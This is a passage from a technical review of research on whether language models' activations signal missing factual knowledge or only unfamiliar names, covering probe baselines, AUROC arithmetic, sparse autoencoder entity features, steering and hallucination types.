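| HotpotQA | Original | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 |
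| HotpotQA | No comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Explain | Original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain | Separate domains | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

Two of these margins differ from the printed ones. Seo and colleagues print a margin of 0.085 for the original Mintaka, but the scores they report differ by 0.104. For the original HotpotQA, they give the baseline as 0.701 in one place and 0.684 in another. The lower figure matches the baseline for HaluEval, a different dataset, so it is probably a copying error. Using it would raise the margin to 0.122.

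On ParaRel, the probe's score fell from 0.888 to 0.703 when the domains no longer overlapped. Much of the original score therefore depended on the probe having seen the same kinds of question in training. However, its margin over the baseline doubled, from 0.062 to 0.128. Seo and colleagues conclude that probes use more information about the model once the shortcuts are weaker.

The other sets support that conclusion unevenly. The margin on Mintaka hardly changed, and on Explain it shrank by more than half. HotpotQA shows a large gain in AUROC, but the probe's accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points above the baseline's after the comparison questions were removed.

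### Problems with subtracting scores

AUROCs can't be added the way the formula adds them. If neither the question nor the model's state carried any information, each would score 0.5, and the sum would be a perfect 1.0. The margin is a gain over the baseline, and the same information produces a smaller gain when the baseline is already high.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the two sources of information are independent among right answers and among wrong answers, and that each gives normally distributed scores with equal spread. Let *z* of an AUROC be the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the curve below it. Then

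*z*(both)² = *z*(question)² + *z*(model)².

Under this rule, information that scores 0.70 alone adds 0.20 to a useless baseline of 0.50 but only about 0.03 to a baseline of 0.826. For ParaRel, the rule implies that information about the model would score about 0.78 alone on the original set and 0.69 with separate domains. The margin may therefore have doubled even though the model-side signal got weaker. These assumptions are rough, and real probes may combine the two sources badly, but a growing margin alone is poor evidence of a stronger model-side signal.

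Popularity causes a different problem. A subject's fame is a property of the question that an encoder may pick up from the name, but models also know more about famous subjects. Suppose an ideal detector tracks exactly which facts a model knows and scores 1.0 on a test set where fame alone scores 0.80. Subtracting the fame score leaves the detector with only 0.20, even though it never used fame.

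Seo and colleagues present AQE as a case of Shapley analysis, which divides a joint result among its contributors. A full Shapley value averages over all the orders in which the contributors could be added. AQE uses only the order that puts the question first, so the question gets the credit for everything it shares with the model's information. In the example, the model's information would get 0.50 if it came first, and 0.35 if the two orders were averaged.

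The subtraction can also overstate self-awareness. A small encoder may miss cues in the question that a larger model can use, and the margin then includes the effect of those cues. The margin therefore isn't a reliable upper or lower limit on how much a probe draws from the model's own knowledge.

Crude baselines can miss a lot. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from several sets, including SQuAD with the supporting Wikipedia passages removed. For one or two models on each set, they compared three predictors of which answers would be right: surface features of the question such as its length, the model's own yes-or-no judgment averaged over 20 samples, and the average judgment of all the models.

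| Test set and model | Surface features | Own judgment | All models' judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.536 | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.635 | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.662 | 0.474 | 0.532 |

On SQuAD, the surface features were almost useless, while GPT-4o's own judgment scored 0.731. The average judgment of all the models did slightly better, though most of them have no access to GPT-4o's internal state, so beating the surface features does not show that GPT-4o's score came from self-knowledge. On LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, the surface features easily beat GPT-4o's own judgment.

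Moran and Whiting also looked at cases where one model reported that it could answer a question and another reported that it couldn't. The more confident model was barely more likely to do better, and the effect disappeared between models of similar overall accuracy. These results concern self-reports, and a probe might still find information in the models' activations that those reports omit.

### Another language model as the baseline

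A stricter test replaces the small encoder with a language model as large as the one under study. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on each model's activations at the end of a question to predict whether a chosen target model would answer correctly. If a model's activations carry private information about its own knowledge, a probe on the target's activations should predict more accurately than probes on the other models' activations.

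On complete test sets, the target's own probe mostly had no clear advantage over probes on other models. When the other models included the larger Qwen3 32B, the target's own probe beat the best outside probe on TriviaQA by 0.018 for Gemma, tied it for Llama, and lost by 0.010 for Qwen 2.5. On Mintaka, Llama 3.1 8B's own probe led by 0.002. Seo and colleagues had tested the slightly older LLaMA-3-8B on Mintaka and found a margin of 0.104 over the small encoder. They used a different probe and training method, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that much of the 0.104 comes from the encoder's weakness.

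A second language model may be too strong a baseline, however, because it has knowledge of its own. The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a sign in Gemma's activations that Gemma knows a fact will usually predict whether Llama answers correctly too. Subtracting Gemma's score would remove the kind of signal that a test of ignorance is meant to detect.

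For this reason, Ashuach and colleagues also scored the probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. On factual questions, each model's own probe now scored higher, by 0.015 to 0.034 averaged over layers. The lead was near zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, as expected if it came from recalling facts. There was no such lead on mathematics questions.

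The effects are small and the scores are low. The published figures imply that on TriviaQA Gemma's own probe reached about 0.53 and the best outside probe 0.50. The comparison probably also inflates the gap, because the other model's result on these questions is always the opposite of the target's, so any sign of the other model's knowledge pushes the outside probe toward the wrong prediction. Still, the model's own probe did better for all three models on all three factual sets, which would be surprising if none of them had any private information.

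Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, reached a more negative conclusion. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's were 78.2% accurate. But Llama gets about 78% of MMLU right, so always predicting success would do about as well. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence about whether Llama has information about its own accuracy that Qwen lacks.

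### Detectors on unfamiliar test sets

Shortcuts that work on one test set tend to fail on another, so testing a detector on a different set is another way to find them. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined RAGTruth, a collection of model answers based on supplied documents. Its three tasks are answering questions, summarizing news, and describing businesses from data in JSON, a structured format with many brackets and labels. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the business descriptions, 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries.

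A rule that flags every business description and nothing else scored an AUROC of 0.712. Two trained probes scored 0.704 and 0.714, and ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses attention and MLP activity, scored 0.733 or 0.746 depending on the version. Within single tasks, where the rule is useless, the first version of ReDeEP fell to 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions, which is worse than guessing.

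Dubanowska and colleagues then used SQuAD to test detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth. The model again had to answer from a supplied passage. A simple linear probe's score dropped from 0.795 to 0.514, and all five methods scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Different labeling may explain part of the drop, because people labeled RAGTruth, while a language model labeled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with references. The results also concern answers that depart from a document, which can happen regardless of what facts the model knows.

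In tests with documents, a probe can sometimes predict the label from the answer alone, so a probe with a high score may not be using the document. Magata and Shimomura tested this in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* by removing the question and the document and keeping only the answer. On a set of questions about long financial documents, a probe with all three scored 0.97 on a measure similar to AUROC that gives more weight to the flagged cases. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the score above the baseline. The answer was much less predictive on TruthfulQA, where people wrote the answers.

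A score doesn't always need to come from the model that writes the answers. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) train their detector on a second model that reads the document, question and answer, so that it still works when a product changes the model that writes the answers. Checking an answer against a document doesn't require access to the facts stored in the model that wrote it. Predicting whether a model holds a fact is harder from outside, though the results on peer models suggest that another model can do it fairly well.

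Some detectors also work on new data. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on general trivia questions to predict, before the model began to write, whether its answer would be correct. The probes also worked on a range of other knowledge questions, for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and beat baselines that had no access to the models' activations. Xiao and colleagues tested a predictor that saw both the question and the answer. It scored 0.896 on TriviaQA when trained on MMLU, against 0.895 when trained on TriviaQA itself.

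Cencerrado and colleagues take the transfer as a sign of something deeper than the quirks of one test set. It is reasonable evidence against quirks such as JSON formatting or a single badly labeled relation. But a probe that responded to fame would also transfer, because questions about famous subjects are easier than questions about obscure ones in nearly every set of trivia.

Seo and colleagues tried a measure that leaves less room for such cues. They told LLaMA to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On ParaRel, this measure scored 0.692 on the original set and 0.731 with separate domains, where it beat the probe's 0.703. A single number can't represent a topic in any detail, which may be why the new domains didn't lower its score. The measure can still vary with the type of question or the fame of the subject, and on HotpotQA its score dropped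 from 0.777 to 0.738 without the comparison questions.

### Names that only the model recognizes

Question-only baselines are best at exposing cues visible in the text, such as odd spellings, dates and topics. They are worse at exposing the effect of name familiarity. A small encoder cannot detect that "Wilson Brown" is an invented name, but a large model's activations can indicate that the name is unrecognized. Subtracting the encoder's score does not remove this signal, so it is counted as self-awareness even though it reflects familiarity with the name and not knowledge of the fact.

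As a control, Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, put them in a sentence of the form "This text discusses...", and trained a probe on the target model's activations to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. Although the input no longer asked a question, this probe achieved 54% of the original probe's above-chance score (measured from 0.5) on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA, the three factual datasets. The nouns always reveal something about the topic, however, and sometimes which fact the question asks for.

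## Signs of recognition inside the model

Researchers have found internal signals of name recognition in several families of models, and some of these signals separate known from unknown names almost perfectly. The evidence that any of them tracks the particular fact in a question is much weaker.

### Training a model to predict its own success

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models to estimate in advance the probability that they would answer a question correctly. They called this P(IK), short for "I know". For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". The estimate came from an extra output at the last token of the question. This method adjusted all of the model's parameters, whereas training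 a probe leaves the model unchanged.

The table gives AUROCs for the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. Neither version trained on the math word problems.

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, passages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
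| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

General difficulty could explain much of this. For example, sums with longer numbers are harder for nearly any model, and the length is visible in the question. Kadavath and colleagues raised this concern and tested it with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different training text. They compared the models on trivia questions that only one model answered correctly.

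| Trivia questions | Average estimate from model A | Average estimate from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that only A answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that only B answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions it could answer itself. If P(IK) reflected only general difficulty, both models' averages should have been higher on the same set of questions, so the estimate contains some information about the particular model. But the differences were only 0.055 and 0.068, and each model's average was below 0.5 even on the questions it got right.

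They also trained each model to predict the other's results. Model B predicted A's successes as well as A did (both 0.863), while A predicted B's successes less well than B did (0.846 against 0.872). Ashuach and colleagues later used probes and found a similarly small advantage for self-prediction. This advantage need not come from differences in factual knowledge. Models trained on different text will recognize different names, and P(IK) may be higher for names that appeared more often in a model's training data.

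Another result is harder to attribute to the wording of the question. The 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. When Kadavath and colleagues put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the same question, P(IK) rose to 78%. The article both supplies the answer and introduces the subject, so either could have raised the estimate. Removing only the answer from the article, as Şenol and colleagues later did with their documents, would help separate the two effects.

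### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues looked for more specific signals in Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations in a longer but mostly empty form. Given the activations *x* at one token, it computes a long list of numbers *a*, nearly all of them zero, and uses the list to rebuild the original:

*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

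Here *b* is a constant and each *d* is a direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as *x*. Training reduces both the squared error of the rebuilt activations and the number of nonzero entries in *a*. The penalty on nonzero entries forces the autoencoder to describe each state with only a few of them, so an entry often corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as a topic. Researchers call these entries latents or features, and a feature is active when its value is above zero.

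The entities were 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata. Under the labeling rule described earlier, a film counts as known even if the model gave only two of its six attributes correctly. Ferrando and colleagues discarded entities with exactly one right answer, but these are among the most useful for separating familiarity with a name from knowledge of facts, because the model apparently knows one thing about them and not the rest.

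They read the features at the last token of each name and gave every feature a separation score,

*s* = (share of unknown entities on which it is active) − (share of known entities on which it is active),

with the opposite sign for features that mark known entities. A feature that is active on 80% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones scores 0.75. Used as a yes-or-no detector, it would have an AUROC of 0.5 + *s*/2, or about 0.88.

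Ferrando and colleagues wanted features that work for every type of entity, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score across players, films, cities and songs. They excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best remaining features were in the middle layers, and the search yielded one "known entity" feature and one "unknown entity" feature for each model. Their generality is good evidence against explanations specific to one type, such as a quirk in the spelling of basketball players' names, which is unlikely to recur in film titles. It doesn't rule out the possibility that the features track how rare a name is, because unknown entities of all four types tend to have rare names.

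As a further check, they ran the features on 283 songs released after August 2024, which they took as the models' training cutoff.

| Share of songs with the feature active | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" feature | 76% | 55% | 53% |
| "Known" feature | 13.4% | 22% | 6% |

The results are in the expected direction, but the "unknown" feature missed nearly half the songs in both Gemma models. Even if it were never active on a known song, a 53% rate would give an AUROC of only about 0.77. Some misses may come from titles that reuse common phrases or the names of older songs. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some titles may overlap with the training data. New songs with old titles would be a valuable test because the name is familiar but the facts about the song are missing. However, the published rates don't separate these songs from the rest.

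They also considered whether the features merely track how predictable a token is from the words before it. Across a large sample of web text, the correlation between the features and token probability was close to zero, between −0.001 and 0.07. This is weaker evidence than it appears. If a feature is active on a share *p* of tokens, and those tokens differ from the others in average probability by *D* standard deviations, the correlation is about

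*D* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

The "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on about 0.5% of tokens, so even if those tokens differed from the rest by one standard deviation in predictability, the correlation would be only 0.07. Ferrando and colleagues did find that tokens on which the "unknown" features are active tend to be less predictable than average, though they call the effect modest. Comparing only the last tokens of names would be a stricter test.

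### Altered names

The "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B activates on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", which are all small alterations of famous names. The feature may activate because the model failed to retrieve an entity by that name, or because the sequence of letters or words is unusual. For example, "Angry Men" often follows "12" but rarely follows "20".

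The two altered titles contain only ordinary words, which weakens the simplest version of the second reading. The feature is also active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player with a common name. Odd spelling is therefore a poor explanation for the feature as a whole, though it could still contribute in the case of "Joordan". Famous people with unusual names, such as Giannis Antetokounmpo, provide the opposite test, because his name should activate a feature for odd strings but not one for unrecognized names.

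None of these examples separates recognizing a name from storing a fact. A researcher could test the difference by misspelling a famous name and asking which sport "Michael Joordan" played. If the model answered basketball while the "unknown" feature was active, the feature would be marking an unfamiliar name rather than a missing fact.

### What steering can show

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the features and watched how the chat models behaved. They steered by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's instruction:

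new *x* = *x* + α*d*.

In a test of 100 questions about unknown entities, steering Gemma 2 2B with the "unknown" feature brought refusals close to 100% for all four types of entity. The steering strength, α, was between 400 and 550, about twice the overall size of the activations. Steering with the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals. Altering the model's weights so that no layer could write in the "unknown" direction reduced them sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the "known" feature didn't reduce refusals at all.

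The "unknown" feature could plausibly lead to refusal by interfering with recall. In the recall process that Geva and colleagues described, attention in the upper layers extracts the attribute from the subject's name. Steering Gemma 2 2B with the "unknown" feature made the parts responsible for this extraction attend less to the name, and steering with the "known" feature made them attend more.

But an effect on refusals doesn't show what the feature represents. In one demonstration, steering made Gemma 2 2B refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering didn't remove the model's stored facts, so missing knowledge can't have caused the refusal. A model that refuses whenever a name seems unfamiliar would behave the same way, even if it had no separate representation of which facts it lacks.

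Strong steering can also produce behavior that has little to do with recognition. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B where a player named Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. At steering strengths of 200 to 400, it declined to answer. At 500, which is within the range they used for their main results, it described him as a professional soccer player. At 800, it printed stray characters and changed his name to Leo Barnhart.

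Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined whether these features matter at the values they take on ordinary questions. They paired a question about a known entity with a similar one about an unknown entity, copied the feature's value from the second into the first, and measured how much more often the model then abstained. Their measure is the share of the natural difference that the copied value reproduces:

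ρ = (*A*copied − *A*known) / (*A*unknown − *A*known),

where each *A* is a rate of abstention. Suppose a model abstains on 10% of questions about known entities and 60% of those about unknown ones. If copying the value raises the first rate to 12%, ρ is 0.02 / 0.50 = 0.04. A feature that fully accounted for the difference would have a ρ of 1.

On Gemma 2 2B, Che and Li reproduced both the separation of known from unknown entities and the strong steering effect. But the "unknown" feature barely changed abstention at natural values, and copying either feature's values between matched questions transferred only a small fraction of the natural difference. Abstention rose only when they pushed the "unknown" feature beyond its natural range. Their tests did detect effects at natural values for a separate direction that controls refusals of instructions, so the method isn't too weak to find anything.

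They also tried a pair of names for the same entity, one common and one rare. The model answered more accurately when the question used the common name. Copying the "known" feature's value from the common name to the rare one didn't recover that gain, so this feature on its own seems to account for little of what the common name contributes to recall.

A single feature may be too narrow a target. Che and Li also tested a direction defined as the average difference between activations for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this direction's value from an unknown entity strongly affected abstention, but replacing it with a known entity's value did little to reduce abstention on questions about unknown entities. Gemma showed roughly the opposite pattern. These results could arise if several parts of the network carry overlapping information or need to act together. Ferrando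 and colleagues may have found a large effect from altering the weights for a similar reason, since that change acts in every layer at once.

Results from other models vary. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that steering along a direction for knowledge refusals generally makes models refuse more. The effect is strongest in Llama models, moderate in Qwen and weakest in Gemma. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a direction that perfectly separated invented from real entities instead tended to lower the scores of words that begin a refusal.

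That second study also found that the model strongly tended to copy the invented name. In response to "Capital of Norlandia?", the activations in a late layer gave the fragment "Nor" about a 99% probability of being the next token. The part of the activations unrelated to detecting the invented name was about 12 times larger than the part that detected it. A researcher could therefore use a probe to identify the invented country perfectly even as the model made up a capital for it.

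### Refusing or answering by default

Anthropic's researchers examined the default-refusal circuit described earlier by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, and its features for unfamiliar names strengthened the refusal. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known entities and known answers, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess.

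A question about the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy shows how recognition can lead to error. Asked to name one of his papers, the model chose a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them eventually produced a refusal. This fits the idea that the model recognized Karpathy's name but couldn't recall a paper. It is only one case, though, and the researchers chose the label "known answer" by interpreting when those features are active.

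The interventions had limits like those Che and Li later measured. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan's sport. The researchers often had to push features far above their original values to change an answer, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Other models seem to try to answer by default instead of refusing. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found this in the small models it tested, which make up an answer when they attempt a question without having the fact. The difference appears to depend on post-training. The study also broke the models' refusal direction down into features and found that they concerned wording: hedges, official language, polite phrases and apologies. One feature was active on every refusal but also on 49% of wrong answers. A detector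 built from refusals may therefore learn the style in which a model declines, rather than whether it recognizes a name or holds a fact.

Brzezinka found evidence in Gemma-4-12B that familiarity and the decision to refuse are partly separate. Steering along a familiarity direction in one layer could raise refusals about famous entities from 24% to 100% and lower refusals about unknown ones from 73% to zero. Without steering, the familiarity measure separated the seven famous athletes whom the model always declined to describe from the other 35 with an AUROC of 0.955. Among obscure and invented athletes, it predicted refusals hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Activations in later layers predicted these refusals well, so other information seems to affect the decision once a name is unfamiliar.

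### Famous, obscure and invented names

The Bielik study compares the three levels most clearly. Besides the athletes described earlier, Brzezinka collected equal numbers of famous, obscure and invented cities, writers and musicians, for a total of 504 questions per model.

Alongside the probe, Brzezinka used two measures that need no training on labeled examples. Both describe how concentrated the activity is across the neurons in one MLP layer at the end of the question. If *a* is a neuron's activation, its share of the total activity is

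*p* = *a*² / (sum of *a*² over all neurons).

One measure adds up the squares of these shares. If four neurons have equal shares and the rest are inactive, the result is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one of the four has 97% of the activity and the others 1% each, it is about 0.94. The other measure is the entropy of the shares, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is low when activity is concentrated and high when it is spread out. Brzezinka initially expected recalling a stored fact to activate a small set of neurons, and making something up to spread activity more widely.

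The table gives the AUROC of the better of the two measures, at its best layer, for athletes.

| Model | Famous against invented | Famous against obscure | Obscure against invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 |

Choosing the better measure and layer inflates these scores, but only slightly for famous against invented athletes. When Brzezinka chose them on half of the athletes and tested them on the other half, the scores for that comparison averaged 0.93 to 0.97. When the labels for the same comparison were shuffled, the best score exceeded about 0.70 to 0.72 only 5% of the time. By that standard, the smallest model's 0.699 for obscure against invented athletes could be chance.

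What each comparison can show depends on which levels differ between its two groups.

| Comparison | String oddness | Name familiarity | Fact knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous against invented | may differ | differs | differs |
| Famous against obscure | roughly matched | differs | differs |
| Obscure against invented | may differ | low in both, perhaps lower for invented | missing in nearly all cases |
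| Right against wrong answers about famous people | roughly matched | high in both, but not equal | differs |

The comparison of famous and invented athletes mixes all three levels, so its high score can't be assigned to any one of them. The score stays as high when obscure athletes replace the invented ones. In the two smaller models, obscure names were still slightly longer, averaging 3.98 tokens against 3.19 for famous names, and token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.694. But length explains little of the result, because in the larger models, which split names into tokens differently, token count gave only 0.518 while the activity measures still scored 0.971 and 1.000.

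Name familiarity and fact knowledge both remain possible explanations because they differ together in this comparison. The third comparison largely removes fact knowledge as a factor, and its scores are lower. No comparison in the table completely isolates name familiarity, but the second and third together make it a much better explanation than spelling.

The results were similar in other domains. The two measures separated famous from invented entities with scores of 0.95 to 1.00 across all four domains, and famous from obscure ones with scores of 0.96 to 1.00. A probe that Brzezinka trained on one group of people, such as writers, worked almost perfectly on the others. Transfer to or from cities was sometimes much worse, and the lowest score was 0.637.

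Much of that drop came from the wording of the questions. Brzezinka had asked "Who is...?" about people and "What is...?" about cities. When both got the same neutral question, probes trained on writers scored 0.999 to 1.000 at separating famous from invented cities. Probes trained on cities still transferred less well to writers, at 0.82 to 0.98, so wording doesn't explain the whole drop. But a researcher who used different question forms for known and unknown items could easily mistake a difference in form for a difference in knowledge.

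Changing the language of the question reduced the probes' performance less. In the follow-up study, Brzezinka replaced the Polish question with an English one and left the names unchanged. The probes kept 96% to 101% of their original AUROC when distinguishing famous entities from invented ones. On names absent from the probe's training, they kept 98% to 100% in Bielik but only 74% to 93% in Gemma-4.

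The follow-up also provides more direct evidence that the signal depends on exposure. Brzezinka compared each model's familiarity scores for real Polish entities with the entities' page views. The rank correlation averaged 0.57 in the 11-billion-parameter Bielik model, but 0.09 in Gemma-4-12B and 0.11 in Qwen3-14B. Two models in the Polish PLLuM family allowed a before-and-after comparison, because their developers made them by training existing models further on Polish text. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.36 in the version based on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.10 to 0.28 in the one based on Mistral NeMo 12B.

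Each model divided the names into the same tokens before and after this training, so odd strings can't explain the increase. A likely cause is that the models had read more about well-known Polish people and places. But reading more about an entity also teaches a model facts about it, so this comparison can't separate familiarity with an entity from knowledge of those facts.

### Right and wrong answers about famous people

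The fourth comparison comes closest to isolating knowledge of facts. The table breaks down the probe's inconsistent scores mentioned earlier for this comparison and adds the better activity measure. The rule is how many of five answers about an athlete had to be correct under the more lenient grading.

| Model | Rule | Wrong / right | Probe | Better activity measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 4 of 5 | 31 / 11 | 0.824 | 0.716 |
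| 1.5B | 3 of 5 | 23 / 19 | 0.584 | 0.698 |
| 4.5B | 5 of 5 | 26 / 16 | 0.762 | 0.748 |
| 4.5B | 4 of 5 | 17 / 25 | 0.807 | 0.735 |
| 7B | 5 of 5 | 18 / 24 | 0.706 | 0.748 |
| 7B | 4 of 5 | 12 / 30 | 0.897 | 0.703 |
| 7B | 3 of 5 | 8 / 34 | 0.772 | 0.777 |
| 11B | 5 of 5 | 9 / 33 | 0.929 | 0.681 |

The probe's score for the 7-billion-parameter model jumps from 0.706 to 0.897 when the rule changes from five correct answers to four, although the athletes and their activations stay the same. With only 42 athletes and many layers to test, some high scores are likely to occur by chance. In several cases the best layer was one of the first few, where the network has done little processing of the name. The largest model's score of 0.929 is the most promising result, but Brzezinka calls it suggestive and not established.

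Sampling several answers and measuring their disagreement appears to predict wrong answers better, with an AUROC of up to 0.87, but that figure covers all 126 athletes. The wrong answers presumably include nearly all answers about obscure and invented athletes, so a method could score well by separating those athletes from the famous ones.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal of coming errors just before a Gemma chat model begins its answer. They excluded refusals and compared feature values before right and wrong answers about films, cities and songs. The feature that best separated the two reached an AUROC of 0.732. The same feature is active in ordinary text where information is missing or undisclosed, such as a report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation. It therefore comes closer to signalling uncertainty about an answer than a feature for unfamiliar names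 does. But some of the wrong answers were about unknown entities, so name recognition may have contributed to the score.

Even a reliable signal among famous athletes could reflect how famous each one is. All 42 are well known in Poland, but a model has probably read more about Robert Lewandowski than about most of the others, and it will tend to describe the most famous ones better. A stricter test would use two questions about Lewandowski, one the model can answer and one it can't, so that the name is equally familiar in both.

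## Familiar names with missing facts, and known facts in unfamiliar wording

The most informative questions are those about familiar names that ask for facts the model lacks, and those that ask in unfamiliar wording for facts it knows, because a detector of unfamiliar input and a detector of missing facts give opposite answers on them. Most test sets include neither kind.

| Question | Detector of unfamiliar input | Detector of missing facts |
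|---|---|---|
| Familiar, fact held | silent | silent |
| Unfamiliar, fact missing | flags | flags |
| Familiar, fact missing | silent | flags |
| Unfamiliar, fact held | flags | silent |

If each detector flags 95% of the questions with the property it detects and 5% of the rest, as in the earlier example, both have an AUROC of 0.95 on the first two rows. On the last two, the detector of missing facts still scores 0.95, but the detector of unfamiliar input flags 5% of the questions the model can't answer and 95% of those it can, so its AUROC is (0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.05.

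### Errors that depend on the name

A model asked where Barack Obama was born may answer Chicago, because the two names often appear together in its training data. If asked the same about an obscure woman named Brenda Johnston, it may answer Portland, although nothing in particular links her to that city. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues call the first error an associated hallucination and the second an unassociated one.

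They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts based on Wikidata, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. To sort the wrong answers, they masked the subject by blocking attention to the tokens of the person's name. They then compared the model's output probabilities with the name (*P*) and without it (*Q*), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*), where *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2.

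The divergence measures how much masking changes the model's probabilities, and is zero if masking changes nothing. An error counted as associated if its divergence exceeded the average for the model's correct answers. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, and Mistral's totals were similar.

The table shows how well several detectors separated each kind of error from LLaMA's correct answers. The researchers trained separate probes for the two kinds of error.

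| Detector | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Page views contain no information about LLaMA, yet they scored 0.87 on unassociated errors, only 0.06 below the best probe. Name familiarity could therefore explain much of the high scores on those errors. On associated errors, page views were useless and the best probe reached 0.69. That is above chance, so the probe detected something besides fame, but it is too low to rely on.

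The activations show a similar split. When little information from the name reaches the last token, the state there mostly reflects the wording that all the prompts share, so unassociated errors have similar last-token states. In one late layer, the average similarity among these states was about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction. It was about 0.2 among correct answers and also among associated errors, and the states of those two groups overlapped almost completely.

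Cheang and colleagues also sorted the people into three groups by page views. The table gives the shares for LLaMA in the lowest and highest groups.

| Page views | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

They conclude that associated errors may make up a substantial part of hallucinations in practice, since people often ask about popular subjects. But even in the highest group, associated errors were only 14 / (14 + 34) = 29% of all errors. The other 71% combine a well-known person with an answer that depends relatively little on the name, which makes them especially useful for separating familiarity from knowledge. The published scores pool them with errors about obscure people, so they don't show how well detectors handle these errors alone.

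Training a model to refuse produced the same contrast. The researchers trained LLaMA on 1,000 unassociated errors, with the answers replaced by refusals, and 1,000 unchanged correct answers. It then refused 82% of new prompts that had produced unassociated errors, 28% of those that had produced associated errors, and 29.5% of prompts it had answered correctly, so it didn't distinguish associated errors from correct answers. A second version, trained on associated errors instead, refused only 33% of new prompts that had produced such errors.

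### How much the masking explains

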